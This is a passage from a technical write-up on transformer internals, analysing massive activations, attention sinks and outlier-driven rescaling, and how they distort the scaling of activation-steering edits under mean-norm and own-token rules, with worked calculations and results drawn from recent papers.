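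An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each normalised row. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the head adds to the first token's row. The softmax function converts the matches into shares that sum to 1, so a head must distribute all of its attention among the tokens even when none is relevant.

The first token's normalised row is nearly constant, so its key is too. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, these keys occupy a region apart from all other keys, and a head becomes a sink head if its queries align better with that region than with the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that query-key scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while scores with the tokens that carry massive activations were slightly positive, so softmax gave those tokens most of the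 attention. Their value vectors are also nearly constant, so a head that attends to them adds much the same vector at every position, as a bias would.

If massive activations serve to provide this bias, supplying it directly should make them unnecessary. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value, not tied to any token, in every head. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations. Another GPT-2, trained with a learned sink token at the start of each text, still had them.

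However, massive activations and attention sinks need not occur together. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the ICML 2026 version of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, argues that the two occur together largely because modern transformers normalise the input to each block but not the residual stream itself. When the researchers removed this arrangement, the link disappeared. The paper also argues that massive activations act across the whole network, as constants that persist from layer to layer, whereas attention sinks act within individual heads and bias them towards nearby tokens.

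Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 shrinks the first token's norm much more than it reduces attention to that token. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each replacement. For GPT-2 Medium, the loss (the average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale) on held-out web text ended up only 0.025 higher than in a copy with the same amount of ordinary retraining. The first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500 at all layers, while in the original it reaches 3,600. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. The retraining included a penalty for unequal norms, which would explain some of the shrinkage, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it.

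Other experiments have also removed either attention sinks or massive activations without removing the other. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, cites a modified softmax that removes attention sinks but leaves massive activations in place. McClendon and colleagues cite a change to the gradients of the value vectors that removes massive activations but leaves attention sinks. Attention sinks are therefore weak evidence about the norm of a row.

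### Outlier-driven rescaling

A large coordinate can matter even if the next block barely uses its value. It raises RMS(h), and RMSNorm divides every coordinate by RMS(h), so all other dimensions shrink. Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling. They propose that it is the function of residual sinks, the dimensions that are large at most tokens. They see attention sinks as the softmax counterpart, where attention to an almost empty token reduces the shares of all the others.

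The learned gains support this view. In models that rely on the mechanism, the gains of outlier dimensions are far below average, for example 0.006 against about 1. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues trained, the residual sink was dimension 304, and its gain was as low as 0.004. Such an outlier enlarges the divisor in the normalization, but its small gain almost removes it from the output.

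A short calculation shows how far the output can shrink. Let dimension k be the only outlier, and let r = |h_k|/‖h‖ be its fraction of the norm. (The outlier share ρ is a fraction of the squared norm, so here ρ = r².) Write ‖γ‖∞ for the largest gain in magnitude, and suppose that the outlier's own gain is at most ε‖γ‖∞. Since RMS(h) = ‖h‖/√d, the output in dimension i is

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = √d · γᵢ · uᵢ, with u = h/‖h‖

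The vector u has length 1, so its squared coordinates sum to 1. The outlier supplies r² of this sum and the other dimensions supply 1 − r². Squaring the outputs and adding them up gives

‖RMSNorm(h)‖² = d·γ_k²·r² + d·Σ_{i≠k} γᵢ²·uᵢ²

The first term is at most d·ε²‖γ‖∞²·r². In the second, every gain is at most ‖γ‖∞, so the term is at most d·‖γ‖∞²·(1 − r²). Adding the two limits and taking the root gives

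‖RMSNorm(h)‖ ≤ √d · ‖γ‖∞ · √(ε²r² + 1 − r²)

For ε below 1, the right-hand side falls as r rises. With ε = 0.006, the last factor is 1 without an outlier, 0.5 at ρ = 0.75 and 0.1 at ρ = 0.99. The network can therefore scale the whole input to a block up or down by changing one coordinate. The right-hand side is only an upper limit on the norm, but it is close to the actual norm when the other gains are nearly equal, as they were in the baseline that Qiu and colleagues examined.

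Gains on outlier dimensions are larger in some models. In the 51-million-parameter model of McClendon and colleagues, which uses LayerNorm, the gain of the largest dimension fell from about 1.0 to 0.69 during training, while the median for the bulk of the dimensions was about 1.25. If an outlier had 90% of a row's squared norm, it would still supply 73% of the squared norm of the block's input with gains of 0.69 for the outlier and 1.25 for the rest, but only 0.03% with gains of 0.006 and 1. Whether an outlier belongs in the reference norm for an edit therefore depends on the model's gains.

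### Training models with smaller outliers

If a model needs outliers for rescaling, suppressing them should harm the model, and giving it another way to rescale should make the outliers smaller. Qiu and colleagues tested both predictions on 2-billion-parameter models, each trained on 120 billion tokens.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
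| Standard attention, clipped at 100 | – | Diverged |
| Standard attention, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| RMSNorm replaced by a fixed tanh curve | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention with PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention with GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping means replacing any value in the residual stream above a threshold with the threshold itself. Training with standard attention broke down when the threshold was 100 or below. It succeeded at 1,000, but with frequent spikes and a final loss 0.006 higher. With gated attention, in which learned gates can reduce the attention block's output, even clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from disturbing the attention sinks.

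The tanh model transforms each dimension separately, so no dimension can rescale another. The outliers almost vanished, but the loss rose by about 0.25. Part of that increase may be due to the learning rate, which had to be about a ninth of the standard one for training to work. By contrast, GPT-2 Medium's loss rose by only 0.025 when Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm after training. This difference suggests that normalisation matters more during training than when the trained model is run.

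PreAffine and GatedNorm provide the rescaling in other ways. PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned number just before RMSNorm, so a modest coordinate in the stream can act as a large one inside the normalisation. In one model, a dimension had a multiplier of 7.19 before RMSNorm and a gain of 0.06 after it, so the outlier had moved from the stream into the weights. GatedNorm uses the normalised row to compute a factor between 0 and 1 for each dimension, then multiplies the row by these factors. It cut the peak from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006.

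The differences are only a few thousandths, and Qiu and colleagues report one loss per setting, with no measure of how much repeated runs would vary. The results from the larger models are more persuasive. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8 and reduced the drop in accuracy when the model ran with 4-bit numbers from 1.5 points to 1.2. Qiu and colleagues leave open why rescaling helps training.

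Developers thus have their own reasons to adopt such gates, and future models may well have smaller outliers. These may not be negligible, though, since even the peak of 430 is above the threshold of 100 for a massive activation.

Vemula's experiment points towards persistence as a cause of massive activations. If they arise because one stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer, separating the two functions should remove them. Vemula gave small models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, a second, protected stream that blocks could add to but never erase, and the models predicted the next token from this stream alone. The protected stream still developed an outlier. In the 290-million-parameter model, the mean magnitude of its largest dimension was 7.0 times that of the median dimension, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. The outlier was 3.36 times as large at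 the first token as on average over all tokens, compared with 1.01 times in the standard model. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised this first-token ratio to 4.69.

Vemula concludes that models rebuild massive activations wherever they read out their answer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The protected stream receives its content from the working stream through a learned map that starts out as an exact copy. The working stream had an outlier in the same dimension, so the model may have passed that outlier on rather than rebuilt it. A ratio of 7.0 is also far below the factor of about 1,000 in the usual definition. In the same tests, normalising the queries and keys in attention reduced the ratio to 6.8 and the first-token ratio to 0.13, with no loss in prediction quality.

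The two sets of results are compatible. Vemula's models had a new place to store information, but they kept RMSNorm and softmax, and so kept whatever made outliers useful. Qiu and colleagues changed how the model rescales its inputs, and the outliers shrank. The design of a future model's attention and normalisation is therefore a better guide to its outliers than its number of streams, but how much of the norm those outliers supply has to be measured at the layer of the edit.

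## Scaling edits by the average norm, and the tokens that inflate it

Each token has its own vector in the residual stream, so setting an edit's length as a fraction of "the norm" requires choosing which norm to use. The mean-norm rule averages the norms over tokens and gives every token an edit of the same length. The own-token rule makes each token's edit proportional to that token's norm. If one sink token has a norm 150 times the usual, the mean-norm rule makes the edits too long at all the other tokens, whereas the own-token rule makes only the sink token's edit too long.

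### The two rules and who uses them

The mean-norm rule sets

a = c · (‖h₁‖ + ‖h₂‖ + … + ‖h_N‖) / N

where the N rows all come from the layer of the edit. They can belong to the prompt that the researcher is steering or to a separate set of texts that the model has processed beforehand. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, took the second course. They were studying a direction that separates a chat model's default persona, the helpful assistant, from the other characters it can play. At a middle layer they added a vector along this direction at every token, and scaled it by the average norm at that layer on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Raj's comparison of 56 tuned edits also used an average over tokens.

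A variant proposed in June 2026 divides the average by the square root of the width:

a = m · mean‖h‖ / √d

This is the mean-norm rule with c = m/√d. When m = 1, c is 1/64, or 1.6%, for a model with 4,096 dimensions and 1.1% for one with 8,192. Since √d is the same for every token, anything that inflates the average inflates this edit by the same factor.

The own-token rule replaces the average with the norm of the row that receives the edit:

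a_t = c · ‖h_t‖

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) scaled edits by the average norm because one fixed length would not suit every layer and model family. In their view, this scaling gives c the same meaning at every layer and in every model. They swept c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The four methods of finding a steering vector used the same code to add it, so any difference between their results came from the direction and the chosen c.

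Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, use the own-token rule with c = 1. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle's prompt contains question marks as placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers rescale each of the other model's vectors to the norm of the activation at its placeholder, then add it to that activation. The vectors can come from any layer or be differences between two activations, so their original norms vary widely. Matching the norms removes the need to calibrate each kind of vector separately.

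Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, write the same rule with an explicit multiplier, 1 by default. They also explain why the vectors are added to the placeholder's row instead of overwriting it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting, the norm at those positions grew by about five orders of magnitude during training.

### Which tokens enter the average

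The mean-norm rule must specify which tokens to average over. Lu and colleagues name the dataset and layer they used for scaling, but not the tokens. They built their persona vectors by averaging over the model's response tokens. If they did the same for the norm, they excluded the first token of each conversation, so a sink there did not affect the average. If they averaged over whole conversations, they included that token, and a sink there could have inflated the average.

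In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) set a = c·‖h‖_ℓ, where ℓ is the layer, to compare 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They don't say which texts or tokens they used to compute ‖h‖_ℓ, or whether it is an average or the norm of the current token. The subscript suggests one number per layer, which would make this the mean-norm rule, but the formula fits either reading.

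The omission is awkward because the paper is about this kind of problem. With unscaled vectors and a fixed coefficient, concepts had seemed to become easier to steer as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues found that the unscaled vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of the norm, with no clear relation to model size, so the models had not received comparable edits. Once they scaled by the norm and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, no significant trend remained. They add that equal fractions of the norm do not guarantee equal functional effects. Massive activations are one reason the effects can differ.

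### One long row among many short ones

A simplified example shows how large the distortion can be. In it, the first token has norm 3,044, calculated from LLaMA2-7B's two largest coordinates on the assumption that both belong to that token. Every other token has norm 20, close to the estimate of 19 for the ordinary dimensions. Real ordinary tokens vary in norm, and their norms grow with depth, but fixing them at 20 isolates the effect of the first token.

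For a text of ten tokens, the mean norm is

(3,044 + 9 × 20) / 10 ≈ 322

which is 16 times the norm of nine of the ten tokens. An edit with c = 0.5 is then 161 long, or 8.1 times an ordinary token's norm, although the researcher intended half. The table repeats the calculation for longer texts. It also includes the root mean square of the norms, which is what comes out if someone averages the squared norms and takes the root at the end.

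| Tokens in the text | Mean norm | Edit at c = 0.5, as a multiple of an ordinary norm | Root-mean-square norm | Edit at c = 0.5, as a multiple of an ordinary norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 322 | 8.1 | 963 | 24 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.26 | 305 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 0.58 | 98 | 2.5 |

The median norm is 20 in all three rows, so an edit based on it would have the intended length of 10.

In general, if the sink token's norm is k times an ordinary one and there is one sink in N tokens, then

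mean norm / ordinary norm = 1 + (k − 1)/N

Here k is 152, so the excess is about 151/N, which falls below 10% only for texts of more than about 1,500 tokens. The root mean square comes within 10% of the ordinary norm only after some 110,000 tokens, because squaring turns a ratio of 152 into one of about 23,000.

The edit's effect on the next block's input depends on its length relative to the row it is added to. Suppose the steering vector is at right angles to an ordinary row and all gains are equal. An edit half as long as the row then supplies 20% of the squared length of the next block's input. With the mean-norm rule and the same c = 0.5, the edit supplies 25% for a text of 1,000 tokens, 61% for 100 tokens and 98% for ten.

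### How strength comes to depend on the prompt

If the average comes from the prompt, the same c is 14 times as strong for a ten-token prompt as for a 1,000-token one. The margin for error seems to be much narrower than that. In an example from Wu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a fluent two-sentence story set in Paris when they added a Paris vector at c = 0.2. At c = 0.35, it produced little but the words "Parisian", "Paris" and "France". This is only one prompt and one concept, but increasing c by a factor of 1.75 made the output useless. In the stylised example, any text shorter than about 200 tokens inflates the mean by at least that factor.

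Punctuation can also change the size of the edit, because LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at the first full stop or newline. If the third- and fourth-largest coordinates, 802 and 477.3, belong to that token, its norm is about 933. Adding a full stop to the ten-token text would then raise the mean norm from 322 to 378 and the edit from 8.1 to 9.4 times an ordinary norm.

Taking the average from a separate set of texts, as Lu and colleagues did, makes the edit the same for every prompt. The error then depends on the lengths of those texts and the order of averaging. For example, if one text has ten tokens and another has 1,000, pooling all 1,010 tokens gives a mean norm of 26. Averaging within each text first and then across the two gives 173, because the short text counts as much as the long one. With c = 0.5, the edit is 0.65 times an ordinary norm in the first case and 4.3 times in the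 second. Either procedure could be described as taking "the average norm on this dataset".

Chatbot conversations often run to hundreds of tokens, so pooling them would keep the error fairly small. At 500 tokens, the mean in the stylised example is 30% too high. An average over short test sentences would be much further off.

Another version of the problem can arise when code computes the average during each forward pass. A model usually processes the whole prompt in one pass and then generates one token at a time, with only the new token's row passing through the layer. Code that averages over all tokens in the current pass therefore scales the edit by the mean norm on the prompt, but by each token's own norm on the answer. For the ten-token prompt, the edit would fall from 161 to 10 at the first generated token.

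### Weak at the sink, overwhelming elsewhere

No token in the example is edited by the nominal 50% of its norm, because the average norm that c multiplies matches neither the ordinary tokens' norm nor the sink token's. In the ten-token text, the edit of 161 is 806% of an ordinary token's norm and 5% of the sink token's. With 100 tokens, the figures are 126% and 0.8%.

The 5% figure for the sink token understates the edit's relative size if the next block's gains on the massive dimensions are close to zero. The edit should then be compared with the ordinary dimensions alone, and its norm of 161 is more than eight times their joint norm of about 19. Normalisation would still keep the resulting input small, because the norm of the full row is large.

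### False sensitivity in layer sweeps

Researchers often look for the best layer by applying the same c at each layer in turn. Under the mean-norm rule, the amount by which massive activations inflate the edit then varies between layers. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at layer 2 and the feed-forward block of layer 31 cancels them. If the ordinary norm stays at 20 and the text has 100 tokens, an edit at c = 0.5 has norm 10 before the massive activations appear, 25 while they last and 10 again after they are cancelled. For the ten-token text, the norm rises from 10 to 161 and then returns to 10. A model that tolerated edits equally well at every depth would therefore seem less tolerant of them while the massive activations last.

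The sweep can be misleading even between those layers, where the massive activations barely change. Ordinary norms usually grow with depth, so the sink token's share of the total shrinks. If ordinary norms grow from 20 at one layer to 60 at a later one while the sink token's norm stays at 3,044, the mean over 100 tokens rises from 50 to 90, and the edit at c = 0.5 drops from 1.26 to 0.75 times an ordinary norm. In hybrid models with sparse full attention, where the largest coordinates peak just before each full-attention layer, the inflation could rise and fall several times across one sweep.

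This could explain part of a result in the audit by Wu and colleagues. At c = 1, the effect of steering rose with depth and peaked in late layers, at about 80% of the depth in all five Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters. If ‖h‖_ℓ was an average that included first tokens, the edits were more excessive at earlier layers than at later ones, and excessive edits weakened the measured effect. A simpler explanation is that the researchers measured how much the edit raised the probability of particular words, such as "Eiffel", and a word's direction acts more directly on the output in late layers, which are closer to it. Repeating the sweep with a median norm would distinguish between the two explanations.

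### Comparing models at equal c

The same inflation affects comparisons between models. Suppose one model has the stylised norms and another has no massive activations, with norm 20 at every token. At c = 0.5 and 100 tokens, the first model gets an edit 1.26 times an ordinary norm, and the second gets one 0.5 times an ordinary norm. The first will probably look easier to steer at low c and easier to break at high c, even if the two respond identically to edits of equal size.

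Unequal inflation of the average norm could partly explain why, in Raj's experiments, the damage from steering tracked c less closely across models than within them. Lu and colleagues plotted the behaviour of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B against steering strength, and Llama abandoned its assistant persona most readily. If their average included first tokens, part of that ranking could come from the scaling. Inflation is less likely to explain the differences in kind they also report, such as Qwen's tendency to claim a human life history and Gemma's tendency to adopt nonhuman characters.

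### The own-token rule at the sink token

With the own-token rule and c = 0.5, the edit at an ordinary token of norm 20 has norm 10, regardless of the prompt's length, its punctuation, or the norms of the other tokens. The rule also removes the part of a layer sweep's false sensitivity that comes from the average norm's effect on edits at ordinary tokens.

At the sink token, the same rule adds a vector of length 1,522, which is exactly the 50% of the row's norm that the researcher asked for, but 76 times the norm of an ordinary token. If the vector is at right angles to the row and spreads evenly over the dimensions, the norm rises from 3,044 to 3,403, and each massive coordinate is 11% smaller after normalisation. A typical ordinary coordinate grows about a hundredfold after normalisation, from 0.004 to 0.45 before the gains are applied. The steering vector now makes up a fifth of the squared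 length of the sink token's input to the next block, which was almost the same for every text before the edit.

This would affect other tokens through attention, because the sink token's key and value vectors would both include a contribution from the steering vector. If the sink token kept its share of attention, it would pass that contribution on to every later token, on top of the edit each had already received. If the change to its key reduced that share, the heads that use it as a sink would attend more to other tokens. Either is possible, and the length of the edit isn't enough to predict which would happen. The change is much milder than setting the massive activations to zero, since they would keep 89% of their normalised size.

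The steering vector also stays in the residual stream. Layer 31 cancels LLaMA2-7B's massive activations, but unless it also cancelled the steering vector, the sink token's row would be mostly that vector when it entered the last layer.

Whether this happens in practice depends on which tokens a method edits and at which layer. Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem for two reasons. Their placeholders follow a label such as "Layer 18:", so none of them is the first token. They also insert their vectors at the second layer, and in Qwen3-8B, one of the models they used, massive activations do not appear until layer 7. Xenos and colleagues describe adding their vector to each token during generation. If that includes the prompt, the sink at its start receives the largest edit of all, but if it covers only the tokens that the model writes, that sink is not edited. An own-token rule that skips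 the first token would avoid most of the problem in a model whose only sink is there.

Matching lengths also doesn't help when outliers dominate a vector's direction. In some of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the activations from every token of the other model's prompt. After rescaling, a first-token vector like the one estimated for LLaMA2-7B would still point almost entirely along two dimensions, and its ordinary coordinates would together have only 0.6% of the total length. The placeholder that received this vector would hold nearly the same values for every text. Torrielli and colleagues take activations only from the last ten tokens of the prompt, which avoids this unless the prompt is very short.

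### How much norms vary between tokens

The best measurements of the spread come from Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They recorded norms in seven models on ten collections of text, ranging from news and fiction to computer code, and computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. At 0%, all norms are equal and the two scaling rules agree. These are their averages over the ten collections, at 75% of each model's depth:

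| Model | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 140.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 89.6% | 126.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 15.4% | 365.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 15.7% | 149.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 13.7% | 220.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 478.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21.1% | 99.6% | 52.7% |

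In the Llama and Qwen models, the norm of the last prompt token varies by less than 10% between texts. Across all prompt tokens, the standard deviation of the norm is 1.3 to 4.8 times the mean. Aparin and Gaintseva trace much of this difference to the start of the prompt. The first token's norm differs from those of later tokens, and the spread stabilizes after the first few tokens. The first token's effect fades as they pool more positions, as the 1/N in the formula predicts.

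The percentages also give a lower limit on how extreme the long rows must be. Suppose that a fraction p of tokens have norms k times the ordinary one and that all other norms are equal. Measured in ordinary norms, the mean is 1 + (k − 1)p and the standard deviation is (k − 1)√(p(1 − p)). Their ratio is

CV = (k − 1)√(p(1 − p)) / (1 + (k − 1)p)

For a mixture of two norms with ratio k, the coefficient of variation is largest when p = 1/(k + 1), where it equals (k − 1)/(2√k). Qwen2.5-7B averaged 478.8%, so k must be at least 94 in at least one of the collections. The corresponding minimum is about 55 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The true ratios could be much higher, because p may not be at the value that maximises the coefficient. The stylised example, with k = 152 and one sink in 100 tokens, has a coefficient of 599%, which is higher than all these averages but of the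 same order as Qwen's.

The choice of tokens therefore matters more than the choice between the two rules, at least for the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. An average over generated tokens or last prompt tokens is close to the norm of each token of that kind, but an average over all prompt tokens may not be close to the norm of any of them. Anyone who steers only the model's answer can avoid this problem by taking the average over answer tokens too.

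Two models in the table are exceptions. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B has a coefficient of 89.6% for generated tokens, against 12.5% for its instruction-tuned counterpart, so an average over generated text is not a safe reference in every model. In Gemma-2-9B, the coefficient is 52.7% even for the last prompt token, and ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect this is because Gemma normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream. Leaving out the first token would not help much here. With c = 0.5 and a mean taken over last prompt tokens, a token one standard deviation below the mean would get an edit slightly longer than its own norm, while a token one standard deviation above would get an edit about a third of its norm. The own-token rule would give each token an edit of half its norm.

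A low coefficient of variation shows only that the norms are similar across tokens. If the same few dimensions accounted for most of the norm at every token, the norms could be nearly equal and still be much too large to indicate the scale of the ordinary dimensions.

### What changes when the first token is left out

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report the same measurement with and without the first token, which few studies do. They were studying how much the residual stream changes from layer to layer, rather than steering. They ran 10,000 passages through each of 16 models, averaged each passage's token vectors at every layer, and summarized the similarity between layers as one number, the effective depth. They compared this number with the value it would have if every layer's update were unrelated to all the others. A positive gap means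 that the layers are more alike than they would be if the updates were unrelated.

Each passage's average includes the token at position 0, so a sink there could affect the result. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on six of the models with several controls. One used only position 1. Another scaled every row to length 1 before averaging, so that tokens with larger norms wouldn't count for more. The others removed the one or three directions along which the passages differed most.

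Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer puts a beginning-of-text marker at position 0, where the norm peaked at 310 times the usual at layer 2. The model's gap was 24% with all tokens and 41% with position 1 alone. In Gemma-3-12b, the norm at position 0 was only 11 times the usual, at layer 7, yet the gap changed sign, from about −17% with all tokens to between 27% and 42% under the various controls. Gemma was the only one of the 16 models with a negative gap, and scaling the rows to equal length was enough to make its gap similar to the other models'.

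Using position 1 alone is a crude control because it discards the rest of the passage along with the first token. It also changed the result for Qwen3.5 substantially. Gahtan and colleagues treat their controls as sensitivity checks, not as better measurements. Scaling the rows is a cleaner test because it keeps every token, and all 16 models had positive gaps after it. The paper's main finding held, but the value for an individual model could depend heavily on one position.

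The smaller spike did more damage because the similarity measure subtracts the average over passages. If the passages have similar lengths, a first-token row that is identical in every passage largely cancels out, however large its norm, and only the part that varies between passages affects the result. A reference norm for steering is computed without this subtraction, so the first token's full norm goes into the average.

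Llama's spike therefore distorts the mean-norm rule more than Gemma's. If 310 and 11 are multiples of an ordinary token's norm, the mean over 100 tokens, including one spike, is 4.1 times the ordinary norm in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2 and 1.1 times in Gemma-3-12b at layer 7. With c = 0.5, the edit's norm would be about twice an ordinary token's norm in Llama and slightly more than half in Gemma.

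## Dimensions that inflate the norm at every token

A residual sink is a dimension that is large at most tokens, so leaving out the first token or taking a median instead of a mean doesn't remove its effect on the norm. Qiu and colleagues found one in each of the four open-weight models they compared. In such a model, the mean-norm and own-token rules can both make the edit far too long relative to the activations in the ordinary dimensions.

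### The edit compared with the ordinary dimensions

In a row h with outlier share ρ, the ordinary dimensions have norm ‖h‖√(1 − ρ). An edit with relative strength c has length c‖h‖. If the edit lies entirely in ordinary dimensions, its length relative to theirs is

c‖h‖ / (‖h‖√(1 − ρ)) = c / √(1 − ρ)

The edit is 1.15 times as strong as intended at ρ = 0.25, 1.41 times at 0.5, twice at 0.75 and ten times at 0.99. The error therefore becomes serious only when outliers supply a substantial share of the squared norm, and it grows quickly as that share increases further.

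Suppose a row has 4,095 coordinates of magnitude 1 and one of magnitude 150. The large one is only 150 times the median, so it doesn't meet the definition of a massive activation. Still,

‖h‖² = 4,095 + 150² = 26,595

so the norm is 163 and ρ is 22,500/26,595, or 0.846. With c = 0.5 the edit is 81.5 long. The ordinary dimensions have a norm of only 64, so the nominal 0.5 is really 1.27. If every token had a row like this, no choice of tokens would change the result.

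### The same edit after RMSNorm

The next block receives a normalised copy of the edited row, so the comparison must also hold after normalisation. Suppose all gains are 1 and the edit is orthogonal to the row.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the row | 163.1 | 182.3 |
| Root-mean-square size | 2.55 | 2.85 |
| Outlier after RMSNorm | 58.9 | 52.7 |
| Length of the original ordinary content after RMSNorm | 25.1 | 22.5 |
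| Length of the edit after RMSNorm | – | 28.6 |

RMSNorm divides the edit and the ordinary content by the same number, so their ratio is still 28.6/22.5, or 1.27.

The outlier is still the largest part of the block's input, and its gain determines how much that matters. If its gain equals the others, the edit supplies 20% of the squared length of the input, the same as it would in a row with no outlier. If its gain is zero, the edit supplies 62%. For values in between, let g be the outlier's gain divided by the gain of the ordinary dimensions. The edit's strength relative to everything else in the block's input is then

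c / √(1 − ρ + g²ρ)

For the example row, a nominal 0.5 stays at 0.5 when g = 1. It becomes 0.78 at g = 0.55, the ratio in McClendon and colleagues' 51-million-parameter model. It becomes 1.27 at g = 0.006, a ratio Qiu and colleagues report. At g = 0.1 it is 1.24, so a gain of 0.1 has nearly the same effect as a gain of zero.

### The case for leaving outliers out

The argument for using only the ordinary dimensions as the reference has three premises:

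1. The next block receives only the normalised row.
2. The gains on outlier dimensions are close to zero, so the block hardly uses those dimensions.
3. An edit's effect depends on its size relative to the content that the block uses.

Blocks in Llama and Qwen models receive only a normalised row by design, but blocks in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two families of open models, receive the raw row. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) explains that these OLMo models normalise each block's output before adding it to the stream and do not normalise its input. No gain therefore shrinks an outlier before it enters a block. Outliers may also be less of a problem in these models, since the largest dimension has only 1.4% of the variance in OLMo-3-7B, against 59% in Qwen2.5-7B. We would expect this if residual sinks exist to control the scale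 of a block's input, as Qiu and colleagues propose, though a single model is weak evidence.

The claim about tiny gains is based on measurements in only a few models. Qiu and colleagues trained a 24.6-billion-parameter baseline in which the gain of the residual sink stood out from the rest in every layer. With GatedNorm, their learned rescaling step, the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73. For the open-weight models, they plotted the activations but not the gains.

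How much a block uses a dimension depends on the product of the gain and the weights that the block applies after normalisation. A large column of weights can therefore make up for a small gain. Anyone can compute this product from a model's published weights. Some blocks depend heavily on one large coordinate, such as the gating channel in Llama 3.2 1B.

The premise about relative size is an assumption, and it faces the most serious objection.

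### The same absolute change in every model

An outlier increases the number by which RMSNorm divides the row, and the full norm increases the edit by the same factor. The two effects cancel. If the edit is at right angles to the row, the edited row has norm ‖h‖√(1 + c²), so after RMSNorm with equal gains the edit's length is

c√d / √(1 + c²)

For small c, the length of the edit after normalisation is about c√d, which does not depend on ρ. With c = 0.5 and 4,096 dimensions, the length is 28.6 whether or not the row has an outlier. Scaling by the full norm therefore changes a block's input by the same absolute amount in models of equal width. Scaling by the norm of the ordinary dimensions instead would reduce the length in the example to 12.3. On this view, leaving outliers out makes the edit too weak.

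The outlier shrinks the ordinary content too, from a length of 64 to 25, and the block's weights adapted to content of length 25 during training. A change of 28.6 is therefore larger than all the ordinary content the block normally receives. In a row without an outlier, the same change would be less than half the length of the ordinary content.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how blocks respond to the absolute size of their input. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* by changing an outlier. Their model, Wan2.1-1.3B, generates video by removing noise in steps, and one of its 1,536 dimensions reaches about 60 times the typical level. They overwrote that dimension at tokens for the first frame and for the top and bottom edges of later frames, then measured what the next block added to the stream at those tokens.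 Setting the outlier to zero increased the attention and feed-forward outputs to between 1.3 and 1.5 times their usual size, while setting it to 2.5 times its largest natural value reduced them to 0.50 and 0.52 times.

These numbers are close to what the normalisation formula predicts. If a block's output is proportional to the length of its normalised ordinary content, which is proportional to √(1 − ρ), growth by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 implies that ρ was originally between 0.41 and 0.56. Making such an outlier 2.5 times as large should reduce the output to between 0.51 and 0.56 of its usual size, which is about what Cheng and colleagues measured. The calculation is rough because they averaged over many tokens and set them all to the same target. A language model might also respond differently.

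The experiment partly supports both sides. Blocks do respond to the absolute size of their input, which is the premise of the objection. But the ordinary content loses influence as it shrinks, so an edit of fixed absolute size makes up a growing share of the output.

The full norm may therefore be the better reference for comparing tokens within one model. The tokens pass through the same weights, so equal absolute changes should have roughly equal effects on a block's output, and scaling by the full norm produces such changes. The norm of the ordinary dimensions may be better for comparing models, because each model's weights are adapted to its own usual amount of ordinary content. Residual sinks are large at most tokens, so they mainly affect comparisons between models.

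Two other parts of the computation also favour leaving outliers out of the norm. Some models normalise queries and keys a second time, after the weight matrices. Cheng and colleagues point out that this equalises the lengths of those vectors but does not undo changes in their direction. Where attention goes then depends less on the edit's absolute size than on its size relative to the rest of the block's input. In addition, if a late layer cancels the outlier but not the edit, the edit's size relative to what remains is c/√(1 − ρ), whatever the gains were in earlier layers.

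None of these studies scaled the same edit by both norms and compared the model's behaviour, so the argument for excluding these dimensions is still based only on the architecture.

### How large the share is in practice

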